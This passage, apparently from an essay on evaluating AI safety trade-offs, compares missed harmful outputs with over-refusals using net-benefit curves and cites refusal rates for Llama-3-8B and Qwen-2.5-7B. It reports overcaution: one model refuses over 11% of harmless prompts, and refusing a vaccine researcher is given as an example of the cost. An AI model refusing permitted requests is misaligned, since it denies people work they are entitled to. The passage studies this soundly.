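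The same approach works for language models. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3-8B produced harmful content for 0.30% of toxic prompts and refused 11.12% of harmless ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. For Llama to be the better choice, λ must be at least 10.12/0.70, or about 14.5. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a miss would have to be more than 14,400 times as bad as an over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that neither strict nor permissive models are best everywhere, and that permissive ones need stronger moderation of their output. Such moderation would lower λ by making a miss less harmful.

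A single curve also gives every miss the same weight as other misses, and every over-refusal the same weight as other over-refusals. Missing a harmful question about pathogens could be far worse than missing one about shoplifting, and refusing a vaccine researcher may do more damage than refusing someone who is idly curious. Evaluators can account for these differences by drawing a separate curve for each subject, but each subject then needs enough harmful prompts of its own.

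Averaging over the range gives a single number again. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* describes such an average, the area under the net benefit curve, and its main limitation, that it treats all thresholds in the range as equally likely. Suppose a miss is between 100 and 10,000 times as bad as an over-refusal. The probability that system B is better than system A is then 82% if every ratio in that range is equally likely, 37% if every order of magnitude is equally likely, and 4.5% if every threshold probability t is equally likely. A weighted average based on people's actual preferences would avoid the arbitrary choice of scale, but someone would first have to find out those preferences.
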